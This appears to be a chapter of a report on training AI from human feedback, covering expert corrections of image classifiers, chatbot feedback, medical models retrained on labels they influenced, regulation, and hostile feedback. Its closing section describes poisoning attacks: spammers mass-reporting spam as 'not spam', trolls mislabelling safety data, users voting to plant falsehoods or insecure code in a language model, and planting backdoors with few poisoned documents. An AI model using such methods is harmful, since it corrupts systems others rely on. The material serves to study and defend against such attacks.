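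### The plant classifier after correction

In the plant study, a plant physiologist looked at the heat maps and decided that the network should never base its answer on the background. The researchers applied this judgement to every training image by marking everything except the leaf as irrelevant. They then retrained the network with a version of the penalty that acts on the same late layer that the heat maps are based on.

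| Accuracy of the hyperspectral network | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original test images | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The correction appears to have made the network slightly worse on the original images, but these still contained the misleading clue. The other two tests removed it, and the corrected network did better on both. In the last test, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. The two tests without the clue used altered images, however, because Schramowski and colleagues had no real test images without it.

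A network trained on ordinary colour images never completely stopped using the background, even with penalty weights ranging from 0.1 to 1,000. The corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that ordinary colour images don't record. An expert's correction works only if the data also contain valid evidence the model can use instead.

### When the displayed reason is not the real one

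All of this assumes that the explanation the expert sees reflects how the model decides. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) tested six correction methods in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* and found several reasons to doubt this.

Researchers used different explanation tools to measure how much each model relied on a misleading patch. One method trained the model on skin images to reduce its reliance as measured by Grad-CAM, the tool behind the heat maps in the plant study. The training partly fitted the model to Grad-CAM, because reliance fell from 35.2% to 0.9% by that measure but only from 63.6% to 34.7% according to LIME, which hides parts of an image and records how the prediction changes.

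An explanation tool can also fail to show the problem from the start. One uncorrected model's poor test accuracy showed that it depended on misleading patches. But its Grad-CAM map of a digit did not highlight the patch, so an expert looking at that map would have seen nothing to correct.

Most of the methods still worked well on images with artificial patches. On pictures of clothing, the penalty devised by Ross and colleagues raised accuracy from 58.3% to 89.4%, about as high as without patches. A method that rewarded the model for using the right region, instead of penalising it for using the wrong one, left accuracy at 58.2%. On the skin images, none of the six methods improved accuracy. When the researchers discouraged one model from using the coloured patches in these images, they discovered that it was using the dark corners. After one round of correction, a model may therefore just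 switch to another bad reason.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried arbitrary feedback, which marked regions regardless of where the patch was. One method, CDEP, improved accuracy on digits by 17.8 percentage points with arbitrary marks and 18.2 with correct ones, so it hardly mattered whether the marks were correct. Another, RBR, lost 22.1 points with arbitrary marks. A developer would need to check that arbitrary corrections don't produce the same improvement before crediting an expert's corrections for it.

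More recent results are also mixed. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) tested counterexamples, the penalty and a combination of the two to make a model that classified people in photographs as male or female use the person instead of the surroundings. Many of the 22 versions focused more on the person, but only two were more accurate than the original model's 74.6%, and the better of them reached 75.4% on a small test set. The version whose heat maps most closely matched the person's outline was only 66.1% accurate.

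As in the plant study, the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, so by ignoring the surroundings the model may have lost clues that worked in that collection but would fail elsewhere. The outlines that defined the relevant region also included clothing, so the corrections could not stop the model from relying on it.

### What corrections ask of experts

Most of these studies simulated the expert's feedback. In *IMIL*, Rao, Fisher and colleagues (2024) instead asked three radiology residents to correct a model that detected tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Late in training, the system showed each resident the 20 images on which the model was most confidently wrong, each with a heat map, the model's prediction and the true diagnosis. The resident selected the relevant squares on a four-by-four grid, and the system blacked out the rest before training continued.

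Each resident spent less than 30 minutes on this. Rao and colleagues report a 4.2% improvement in accuracy, which would be five or six more of the 132 test images classified correctly if they mean percentage points. But the system asked for feedback only on wrong predictions, so it would not have exposed the faulty reasons of a classifier like the one for sugar beet, which was nearly always right.

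Penalties can require fewer corrections than counterexamples. When Friedrich and colleagues compared the two methods, the penalty devised by Ross and colleagues needed only a few dozen marked images to overcome the patches, while counterexamples needed considerably more.

Correcting a system may also lower people's trust in it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) had 153 crowdworkers review the output of a supposed face detector. Those who could correct its mistakes, and were told that it would learn from the corrections, trusted it less and thought it less accurate than the others did, even when its accuracy rose from 70% to 90% during the study. Fixing errors may make people notice them more. If experts react the same way, doctors who help improve a hospital's tool could end up not wanting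 to use it.

### Five forms of feedback on a chatbot

When a chatbot searches the internet, people can directly inspect some of the reasons for its answers. If it gives a bad answer about hypoallergenic dogs, it may have searched for the wrong thing, or found a good page and ignored the relevant part. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment*, Xu, Ung and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on these steps with simpler kinds of feedback.

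They had paid crowdworkers talk to several chatbots, including BlenderBot 2 and SeeKeR, and give feedback on every reply. The workers first marked the reply as satisfactory or not, and described in their own words what was wrong with a bad one. They then chose the kind of fault and corrected it by writing a better search query, selecting the relevant part of the search results or writing a better reply. The researchers trained versions of the two chatbots on different parts of this feedback and had people rate the new replies:

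| Feedback used in training | Good replies, BlenderBot 2 | Good replies, SeeKeR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.2% | 49.3% |
| Written comments | 37.0% | 51.3% |
| Ratings (good or bad) | 37.8% | 55.5% |
| Better replies | 40.3% | 52.2% |
| Corrections to the faulty step | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Corrections to the faulty step, plus ratings | 47.0% | 59.1% |

Corrections to the faulty step helped most, especially when combined with ratings. They have an advantage over corrections to a heat map, which only depicts the model's process, because a better search query changes what the chatbot reads.

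The ratings figures come from a method called DIRECTOR, which trains the chatbot to estimate whether each possible next token fits a good reply or a bad one. Two other ways of using the same ratings worked less well on BlenderBot 2, so the table compares training methods as well as kinds of feedback.

This matters most for written comments, which came last. Xu and colleagues trained the chatbots to reproduce the comments, with markers to separate them from ordinary replies. A chatbot can learn to write "you should have listed small breeds" without learning to list them. The researchers expected that better methods might make comments more useful.

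The researchers did not measure how long each kind of feedback took. A rating needs one click, while correcting a step means working out what went wrong and then writing a query or searching through results. For SeeKeR, ratings worked better than rewritten replies, even though rewriting takes much more work. The comparison favours detailed feedback in one respect, because the workers gave every kind on the same conversations, when someone could probably rate several replies in the time it takes to correct one.

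Xu and colleagues warn that unpaid users might abandon a chatbot that kept asking for details, and suggest that ratings or free-form comments may suit a public service better. Experts may be more willing to give detailed corrections as part of their job, but their time costs more. Reusing corrections to train later models can spread some of that cost. For example, corrections collected from chatbots with about 3 billion parameters helped to train the 175-billion-parameter BlenderBot 3, which gave good replies 64.8% of the time. Its training also included other conversations, so the corrections do not account for the whole result.

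### Training language models on experts' critiques

Experts can often explain in writing what they cannot mark on an image or convey with a rating. Dix and colleagues imagine a teacher who prefers one of two explanations of a scientific concept and adds that its vocabulary is better suited to middle-school students. In 2025 they described human explanations to AI systems as largely unexplored, and left the question of how to train on such comments to future research.

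Methods that could train a model on experts' critiques now exist, but the evidence for them comes mostly from ordinary users. Kleine Buening and colleagues' self-distillation and SLIFT, both from 2026, train on what users write after an answer, and either could use a doctor's critique instead. SLIFT separates corrections that any valid answer must satisfy from optional preferences, which might be especially useful because clinicians often disagree about such preferences. OpenAI has not explained how it used its clinicians' written responses and analyses in training, so it is still unclear how much a language model gains from an expert's critique compared with the same expert's rating, or whether the gain justifies the extra time.

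Critiques of a model's reasoning face the same difficulty as heat maps, because the reasons a language model writes down may not be the ones that produced its answer. After an expert corrects it, a model might learn to recite the leap-year rule and still wrongly call 1900 a leap year.

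## Medical AI retrained on the decisions it has influenced

Hospitals collect expert feedback on AI without asking for it, because clinicians record their decisions as part of their work. Suppose a program flags a possible tumour on a scan, and a radiologist agrees and writes the finding into the report. The program's maker later uses the report as a label, the answer that the next version should learn to give. If the flag was wrong, the next version learns the mistake as the correct answer.

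The radiologist's agreement is confirmatory feedback, and its value depends on whether the radiologist would have found the tumour without the AI's flag. A report that records only the final finding doesn't show this.

### One round of the loop

An invented example shows how much damage one round can do. Out of 1,000 scans, 100 show a tumour. The software flags 90 of these and 90 of the 900 clear scans. Radiologists confirm the 90 real tumours, reject 45 of the false flags and accept the other 45. They also trust the software when it flags nothing, so they miss the remaining 10 tumours.

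| Illustration only | In reality | According to the stored labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with a tumour | 100 | 135 |
| Share of tumours that the software flagged | 90% | 100% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 50% | 75% |
| Share of clear scans wrongly flagged | 10% | 5.2% |

A third of the positive labels are now false. The labels also make the software look better than it is on every measure, because it helped to produce them. The next version will be trained to flag scans like the 45 accepted ones, so it will probably flag more of them. If it flags 120 clear scans and radiologists again accept half, 60 of the 150 positive labels (40%) will be false.

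### Predictions that make themselves come true

Treatment decisions can make a false prediction come true, so labels based on what happened to the patient can mislead, even though they seem safer than labels based on a radiologist's opinion. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) consider a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. If it wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors who believe it may switch to palliative care, which relieves symptoms without treating the illness. The patient then dies, and the prediction looks correct in the hospital's records. If the model wrongly predicts that a patient will survive, the patient gets treatment and dies anyway, so the label is still accurate.

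The researchers simulated this with about 31,000 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital between 1996 and 2019. They trained models on the earliest records and updated them year by year. Whenever a model predicted death for a patient who survived, the simulation could change that patient's label to "died" before the next update.

When the researchers updated one type of model on the true labels, it improved over the years and did much better than a version they never updated. When they updated it on the corrupted labels, it did worse than that version. A hospital therefore can't tell whether an update will help unless it knows how much the model has influenced the new labels.

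The models' false positive rate, the share of survivors they wrongly predicted would die, started at 20% and rose with repeated updates. It rose even though the researchers reset the model's threshold (the score above which it predicts death) after each update to bring the rate back to 20%. The data they used for this included the false labels, so the rate was 20% on those data but higher for new patients.

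In one test, the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, failed to reveal the problem. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who dies than to a random one who survives. It stayed stable while the false positive rate climbed, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the same order but predicted death for more of them.

### How much clinicians' trust matters

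Adam and colleagues also varied how often the simulated clinicians followed the model instead of their own judgement, from 50% of the time to always. The false positive rate rose more slowly when the clinicians followed the model less often.

In a more realistic variant, clinicians trusted the model less as its false positive rate rose. This slowed the damage for one type of model but not for another. The simulation set trust using old, uncorrupted data, and the second model's rising threshold made it look more accurate on that data, so clinicians had misleading evidence about when to distrust it.

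A follow-up paper, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), defines error amplification as the decline in a model's performance when it is updated with data that its own predictions have corrupted. In this paper's setup, each false prediction of death becomes a false label with probability p. Most of the experiments set p to 1, as if the model made every decision by itself.

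That is an extreme assumption. About 10% of the patients in the data died, so 900 of every 1,000 would survive. With a false positive rate of 20% and p at 1, the first update would add 180 false deaths to the 100 real ones, and nearly two-thirds of the recorded deaths would be false. Most hospitals would notice that. The researchers call their analysis a worst case, and it is better evidence of how the loop works than of how fast a real model would decline.

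They also tried lower values of p. One model had a false positive rate of 20%, but half its errors never became labels. It declined less than a model with a 10% rate whose errors all became labels, although both began with about the same number of false labels. Raising the threshold removes only the errors near it and leaves the most confident ones, while random correction removes some of each. This suggests that clinicians who catch errors are especially valuable. But clinicians don't catch errors at random, and they may be most likely to miss plausible-looking ones.

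### Remedies tried in simulation

Developers can slow the feedback loop by choosing a threshold that produces fewer false positives before they release a model. They often choose the threshold with the highest F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms. On the intensive care data, this gave a false positive rate of 19%. Adam and colleagues found that a threshold with a 9% rate reduced accuracy only slightly at first and gave better results in later years.

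The performance of simpler models also declined less when labels were corrupted. A neural network with four hidden layers eventually did better than logistic regression, the simplest model tested, when trained on true labels. But the network declined much faster with corrupted labels and an initial false positive rate of 20%, because a larger model has more capacity to learn individual false labels. Standard techniques that keep a network from fitting its data too closely reduced the decline substantially.

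Updating the model more often did no significant extra harm when the trainers kept all the older data. When they kept only recent records, frequent updates made the model worse because corrupted labels made up a larger share of the data. Updates made within hours, like Cursor's, depend on this kind of recent data.

The researchers then tried to clean the labels themselves:

- **Discarding predicted positives.** Trainers throw away every new case in which the model had predicted death, whether or not it was right. This worked best on the intensive care data in both papers, although it also discards many genuine deaths.
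- **Reweighting.** An algorithm gives less weight to new examples that pull the model away from a trusted set of clean ones. This came second, but it held the model back when there was no error amplification to prevent.
- **Adjusting for a known error rate.** Training discourages extreme confidence on positive labels, because some of them are probably false. It helped less, but it is cheap and easy to add.
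- **Searching for individual false labels.** Three methods tried to identify the corrupted examples. On a small set of credit records, none did better than chance.

The search probably failed because false labels usually stand out by contradicting the model, and these agreed with it.

Asking clinicians whether a prediction was right is unreliable once the prediction has influenced them. Adam and colleagues suggest recording a clinician's opinion both before and immediately after the prediction for a random sample of patients. The difference would show how much the model changes clinicians' minds. They recommend only a sample because recording opinions for every patient would disrupt care.

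A silent trial, a common safety check before release, can't detect the feedback loop. The model makes predictions for current patients, and the trial can measure their accuracy. But the predictions can't affect treatment because clinicians don't see them.

### When a successful warning looks like a mistake

An accurate model can also make its future training data misleading. Suppose 60 of every 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results would die without early treatment. A model warns doctors about these patients, the doctors treat them early, and only 20 die. A new model trained on these records learns that the pattern carries a 20% risk of death. If doctors give early treatment only when the predicted risk is above 30%, they will stop treating these patients early once the new model replaces the old one, and deaths will rise back to 60 in every 100.

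Liley, Emerson and colleagues analyse this problem mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021). Once a risk score guides treatment, it affects patients' outcomes, so a replacement trained on those outcomes gives misleading risks. Adam and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of error amplification because no error is involved and the remedies are different. Discarding false positives would not help here, since these patients really were in danger.

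Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), simulated the effects with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. They used one model that predicted death and another that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) gives the results:

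| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| Hospital uses the death model, then retrains it once | It loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses the kidney model, then builds a death model | The death model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| Hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients not in danger whom the model correctly leaves unflagged, so lower specificity means more false alarms. The second result is a particular problem for hospitals because a team building its first model for predicting deaths may believe its data is clean when a different model has already altered it by changing how doctors treated kidney injury.

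The same effect can mislead a hospital that only monitors a model. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026) simulated doctors treating patients whom a model had flagged and preventing some of the bad outcomes. As treatment became more frequent and more effective, the model's measured accuracy fell sharply, although its predictions were as good as before. A hospital might respond by retraining or abandoning a model that was helping patients.

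Vaid and colleagues recommend tracking when predictions influence clinical decisions, because most of the proposed remedies need this information. They also advise simulating a model's updates separately for each hospital that plans to use it.

### Getting radiologists to report disagreements

In radiology, the most direct evidence of an AI error is a radiologist's decision to reject the AI's finding. Hospitals and AI makers seldom collect this evidence well, according to a discussion at the European Congress of Radiology on 5 March 2026 (reported by Carey, 2026, in *ECR*).

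Sergey Morozov, an AI consultant, described a pilot that aims to let radiologists reject a seriously wrong AI finding inside PACS, the system they use to view and store scans. He stressed that somebody has to check these rejections. Without a check, a mistaken rejection would enter the training data unquestioned, just as an acceptance would.

Few radiologists report disagreements with an AI to its maker. Hugh Harvey, a radiologist who also works for the consultancy Hardian Health, said that busy colleagues were unlikely to search the documentation for an email address to report one case. Some audience members feared that a recorded disagreement could be used against them. If a radiologist overrules a correct flag, the record is evidence of the mistake, but a radiologist who accepts a false flag can at least point out that the software made the same mistake.

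Harvey informally estimated that radiologists disagree with the AI in up to 5% to 10% of reports, though he said many of the discrepancies are harmless. At 5%, a department that reads 1,000 scans a week with AI would have 50 disagreements. If radiologists formally reject the AI's finding in five of those cases and the maker counts everything else as agreement, the other 45 are recorded as feedback that the AI was right. A maker could avoid this by comparing the AI's finding with the final report instead of counting clicks.

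Harvey also argued that trends matter more than single cases. If every radiologist in a department consistently disagrees with the AI, the AI is at fault; if only one does, the problem may be that radiologist. The first inference is sound, but the second is risky when everyone has seen the AI's answer first, because the one who disagrees might be the only one still reading the scans independently.

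Products that learn from these reactions are still rare. In *Physician-in-the-Loop Active Learning in Radiology Artificial Intelligence Workflows*, Luo, Yousefirizi and colleagues (2025) write that they know of few, if any, commercial radiology products explicitly designed for active learning, in which the model selects the cases it would learn most from and experts label them. They propose a process in which radiologists accept, reject or edit the AI's results during normal work, and AI scientists oversee the retraining.

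Time is one obstacle, since hospitals don't currently pay radiologists for labelling. Active learning reduces the work, and in some studies models needed labels for only 5% to 50% of the data to match models trained on all of it. Luo and colleagues add that checking a label the model has suggested is easier than creating one. This saves time, but it also raises the risk that the model will be retrained on labels it has influenced, because the radiologist starts from the model's answer.

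Radiologists can form an independent opinion if they make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's result. In an example from González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, a radiologist makes an initial diagnosis of blood clots in the lungs, then adds small clots that the AI found and corrects the AI's outline. If the hospital stores both versions of the diagnosis, the AI's maker can see what the radiologist found alone and what the AI contributed. But the AI saves less time when the radiologist has to read the whole scan first.

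### Whether to update at all

A maker could avoid these loops by never retraining, but a fixed model also gets worse as scanners, patients and diseases change. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* (2026), models that predicted which emergency patients would need admission had an average AUC of 0.89 over six years with regular retraining and 0.875 without it. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (2026) found that the typical gap between predicted and actual risk was about 3 percentage points with weekly retraining and 5 with none.

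These gains are modest, and both studies replayed past records, so the models' predictions could not have affected the admissions they learned from. The results show the benefit of updating on clean labels, whereas Adam and colleagues' results show the effect of updating on contaminated ones.

Makers complain that regulation has made updates too slow and expensive. González and colleagues agree, arguing that the cost of a new approval led small companies in particular to delay updates and leave outdated systems in use. In the EU, independent organisations called notified bodies assess medical devices, and in July 2023 only seven of the 35 on one public list offered an audit within a year. In the US, only 2% of the AI devices approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had reported an update with new data.

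Regulators have good reason to require a review, because a trial provides evidence about the version the maker tested, and retraining produces a different one. The new version might be better on average but worse for one group of patients, or it might look better only because the old version influenced the test labels. If makers could retrain without any check, the original approval would soon provide little information about the software hospitals were using.

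### Approving a change before it happens

The FDA's compromise is the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits the plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The maker can then carry out the planned changes without a new application for each one. The agency finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. The guidance covers all three main routes to the US market (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

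A plan has three parts, which Jha, in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, summarises:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the changes it intends to make. For tumour software, this might be retraining on images from new models of scanner.
2. **Modification protocol.** The maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, including the standards that a new version has to meet.
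3. **Impact assessment.** The maker sets out the benefits and risks of the changes and how the protocol will control the risks.

Any change outside the plan still needs FDA review if it would have needed review without the plan. For example, a maker could not use a plan for tumour software to add heart disease diagnosis, because that would be a new use.

An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps users position an ultrasound probe to image the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and later highlighted its use of a change control plan. The plan allowed for future modifications, but this does not mean the software learned from its users' reactions.

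A plan protects against error amplification only if its protocol requires independent labels. Suppose the plan bars any new version that wrongly flags more than 10% of clear scans. A version that flags 140 of 900 clear scans, or 15.6%, should fail. But if radiologists accept half of those flags, their reports will list 70 of the clear scans as abnormal. If the maker tests against those reports, the rate appears to be 70 of 830, or 8.4%, and the version passes. Testing on scans that radiologists had read without the software would reveal the true rate.

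González and colleagues point out that neither the US nor the EU defines how much worse a model has to get before it counts as deterioration, or what to do when an update helps some patients and harms others. Makers have to propose their own answers, which regulators judge case by case.

Generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images, makes it harder to specify every change in advance. A device built on another company's language model may change when that company updates the model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device is sold and rely more on monitoring afterwards. The discussion paper does not set policy (National Law Review, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on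 Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026).

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports judging devices by how independently they act and how serious their errors could be, but warns that a badly calibrated regulatory system could delay patients' access and discourage investment. Relying more on monitoring after release would suit makers who want to reach the market sooner, but it would also make the faults in monitoring more dangerous. A good model can appear inaccurate when treatment prevents the outcome it predicted, and errors that clinicians accept can hide a model's flaws.

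Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, argues that Congress should create specific rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. These hospitals are in a good position to trace how a model influences the decisions it is later retrained on, because they control both the model and the records of how doctors responded to it.

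### Feedback loops in the EU's AI Act

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into use. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The false tumour labels clearly create such a loop if the software keeps learning in the hospital. It is less clear whether the article covers a developer that sells a fixed model and retrains it at its own offices once a year, although the labels would be just as corrupted.

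Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. Providers must follow a written plan and systematically collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. Some of this data may come from the hospitals that use the system. Where relevant, providers must also analyse how it interacts with other AI systems. That analysis could cover the harm Vaid and colleagues found when two models ran in the same hospital, but only if each maker knew about the other's model. Makers of medical devices can include this work in the monitoring that EU device law already requires.

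As González and colleagues describe, the Act also lets a maker document planned changes during the original approval and make them later without a new approval, much as in the US.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. The European Commission had proposed the later date for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, including medical devices, so device makers probably have until August 2028.

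## Hostile feedback: trolls, spammers and poisoned votes

In feedback poisoning, people deliberately submit false feedback, unlike a radiologist who accepts a false flag by mistake. Email providers were dealing with it years before ChatGPT existed, because spammers profit directly when spam filters get worse.

### Spammers who vote on spam

Gmail users can report a blocked message as "not spam", and Google uses these reports to train its spam filter. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how some of the most advanced spammer groups exploited this by reporting huge quantities of spam as "not spam" so that the filter would learn to let it through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how far any of them shifted the filter.

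In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled only 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, another spam filter, useless. In a more focused attack, they stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

People also use false feedback to hurt others. In 2017 users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking in app stores. Bursztein also saw attackers promote innocent people's posts with fake activity so that Google would penalise the owners. He advises companies never to punish anyone based on feedback alone.

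### BlenderBot 3 and its trolls

Meta put BlenderBot 3 online in August 2022 to study how a chatbot could learn from the public. According to *BlenderBot 3* (2022), Meta's report on the project, users could give any message a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they chose a reason, such as "Off Topic / Ignoring Me" or "Rude / Inappropriate", from a short menu. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better. Meta saved the feedback for training later versions, so a troll could not change the chatbot immediately.

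In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) analysed 227,637 of the conversations. Users liked about 2.3% of the chatbot's messages and disliked 2.2%. Crowdworkers who judged samples of these messages rated 89.7% of the liked ones as good, along with 82.5% of those without feedback and about half of the disliked ones. Likes therefore added little to what Meta could have guessed, and although dislikes were more informative, crowdworkers often disagreed with them.

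Xu and colleagues classed a conversation as adversarial if a safety classifier, a model that detects offensive text, flagged more than 5% of its messages. This put about 30% of participants in the adversarial group. They call this threshold relatively arbitrary. In a conversation of average length (23 messages), two flagged messages were enough to exceed it.

Someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly. In adversarial conversations, crowdworkers approved of 80.9% of the liked messages and 76.6% of the messages without feedback. In other conversations, the figures were 91.7% and 84.8%. Likes from adversarial users were less reliable but still had some value. Xu and colleagues think much of this group's feedback was genuine, in which case ignoring every rude user would have discarded it.

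### Scoring users by their record

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for dishonest labels instead of rude words. They assumed that trolls mislabel repeatedly, so they used a user's other labels to help decide whether to trust a doubtful one.

They started with messages that users had labelled safe or unsafe and split them into several parts. For each part, they trained a classifier on the rest of the data and had it predict the labels. This in effect compares each user with everyone else. The trust in a label is the probability that the classifier gives it. If the classifier thinks a message is 60% likely to be unsafe and the user calls it safe, the trust is 0.4. One of their methods then takes the user's record into account:

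score = α × trust in this label + (1 − α) × average trust in the user's other labels

With α at 0.5, the doubtful label scores 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, and 0.3 if they average 0.2. A threshold of 0.5 would keep the label in the first case and discard it in the second.

The main test used real messages but simulated users, each with about ten labels. In one condition, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time. In another, half were "gaslight" trolls, who submitted only unsafe messages that were hard to recognise and labelled them all safe. The table shows how often a classifier trained on the remaining labels misjudged new messages:

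| Method | No trolls | Half trolls | Half gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Combined score for label and user | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove all trolling, with perfect knowledge | 4% | 8% | 5% |

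Removing both users and labels worked best against ordinary trolls, but only 54% of the examples it removed were trolling. The rest were honest feedback, and when no trolls were present, losing such feedback made the classifier slightly worse.

All four filters increased the damage from gaslight trolls. No honest user had labelled similar messages, so the classifier had no correct examples to compare with the trolls' examples. Ju and colleagues considered this kind of trolling realistic but did not solve it.

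Xu and colleagues later applied the idea to 94,428 real votes on BlenderBot 3. Removing users who disagreed with the classifier too often raised the accuracy of a reward model trained on the votes from 80.7% to 82.0%. A reward model trained on 22,928 judgements from crowdworkers reached 88.8%, and one trained on both reached 89.2%. Paying for judgements therefore seems to have helped much more than removing unreliable users. However, the comparison favours the crowdworkers, because other crowdworkers supplied the correct answers for the test.

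Meta used a reward model trained on votes, crowdworkers' judgements and safety data to produce an improved chatbot, BlenderBot 3x. People rated 94.4% of its responses good, up from 85.3%.

In experiments with a smaller version, rewarding good responses did not make the chatbot safer with hostile users. In the most hostile conversations, the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers then trained it to change the subject after unsafe messages, which raised the share above 99%. When it learned a single stock reply for this, it also avoided honest users' questions, and its general quality score dropped from 90.4% to 39.7%. Training it on varied replies, and penalising those replies in harmless conversations, kept it safe and brought the score back to 90.4%.

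### Planting a falsehood with votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one ordinary user could make a language model repeat a chosen falsehood to everyone. The attacker can write prompts and vote on responses but cannot edit the training data directly or write responses. They therefore have to get the model to produce the falsehood some of the time and vote for it when it does. The company later trains the model on these votes along with everyone else's. If the attack works, other people get the false answer when they ask about the subject in ordinary words.

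The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B. They trained with KTO on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The attacks promoted facts about an invented animal, false financial news and an insecure way of writing code.

In the first test, the model chose between a sound answer and a poisoned one. After training, it chose the invented facts 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the prompts used in the attack, up from 5%. It chose the false news 80.7% of the time, up from 34%, and the insecure code 53% of the time. A model with no preference would pick the poisoned answer 50% of the time, so at 51% or 53% the model no longer favoured the right answer but had no clear preference for the wrong one.

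The attack was less reliable on open questions, which are what most users ask. The model wrote insecure code in 60% of its answers, but it usually went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. Even when half of 10,000 training examples were poisoned, only 16% of its answers were poisoned. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than teaching it a new fact. If so, the greater danger is that attacks will strengthen bad habits the model already has, such as writing careless code.

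To find an upper bound, the researchers also put false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user could not do. The model then chose the falsehood on 97% of the multiple-choice questions and gave it on 93% of the open ones. Its score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. General scores also held steady after the attacks that used ordinary access, so a company that checked only general scores would not have noticed anything wrong.

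The attack was much weaker with DPO. The paper reports effects of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers, but Hillel and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those with KTO.

### Whether it would work on a real service

One poisoned example in ten is a large share, ten times what Nelson and colleagues needed against SpamBayes. Hillel and colleagues argue that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. When they mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time.

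In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on poisoned text. They planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Planting a backdoor took about the same number of poisoned documents however much clean text there was, and they found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

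This evidence only partly supports the reply. Souly and colleagues studied attackers who supply whole documents, while a voter can only reward what the model writes. Honest data also rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so little counteracts the backdoor, whereas honest users may vote against a false story about the stock market. The 73% comes from multiple-choice questions on the topic where the model was already wrong a third of the time.

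Honest votes can be scarce, though, which makes it easier for an attacker to reach a 10% share. If users rate one response in a thousand, as Meta AI's users did with hearts, a service that writes a million responses a day collects 1,000 votes. An attacker who adds 100 would cast 9% of that day's votes. On a service a thousand times larger, the same 100 votes would be about 0.01% of the total, and the attack would work only if the number of poisoned votes really does matter more than their share.

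Larger models can also produce the falsehoods that the attack requires. When Hillel and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-5, it did so in 43% of attempts, but they could not test how training on the votes would affect the model. They acknowledge that commercial services may have safeguards they cannot evaluate, and say they have contacted the major providers.

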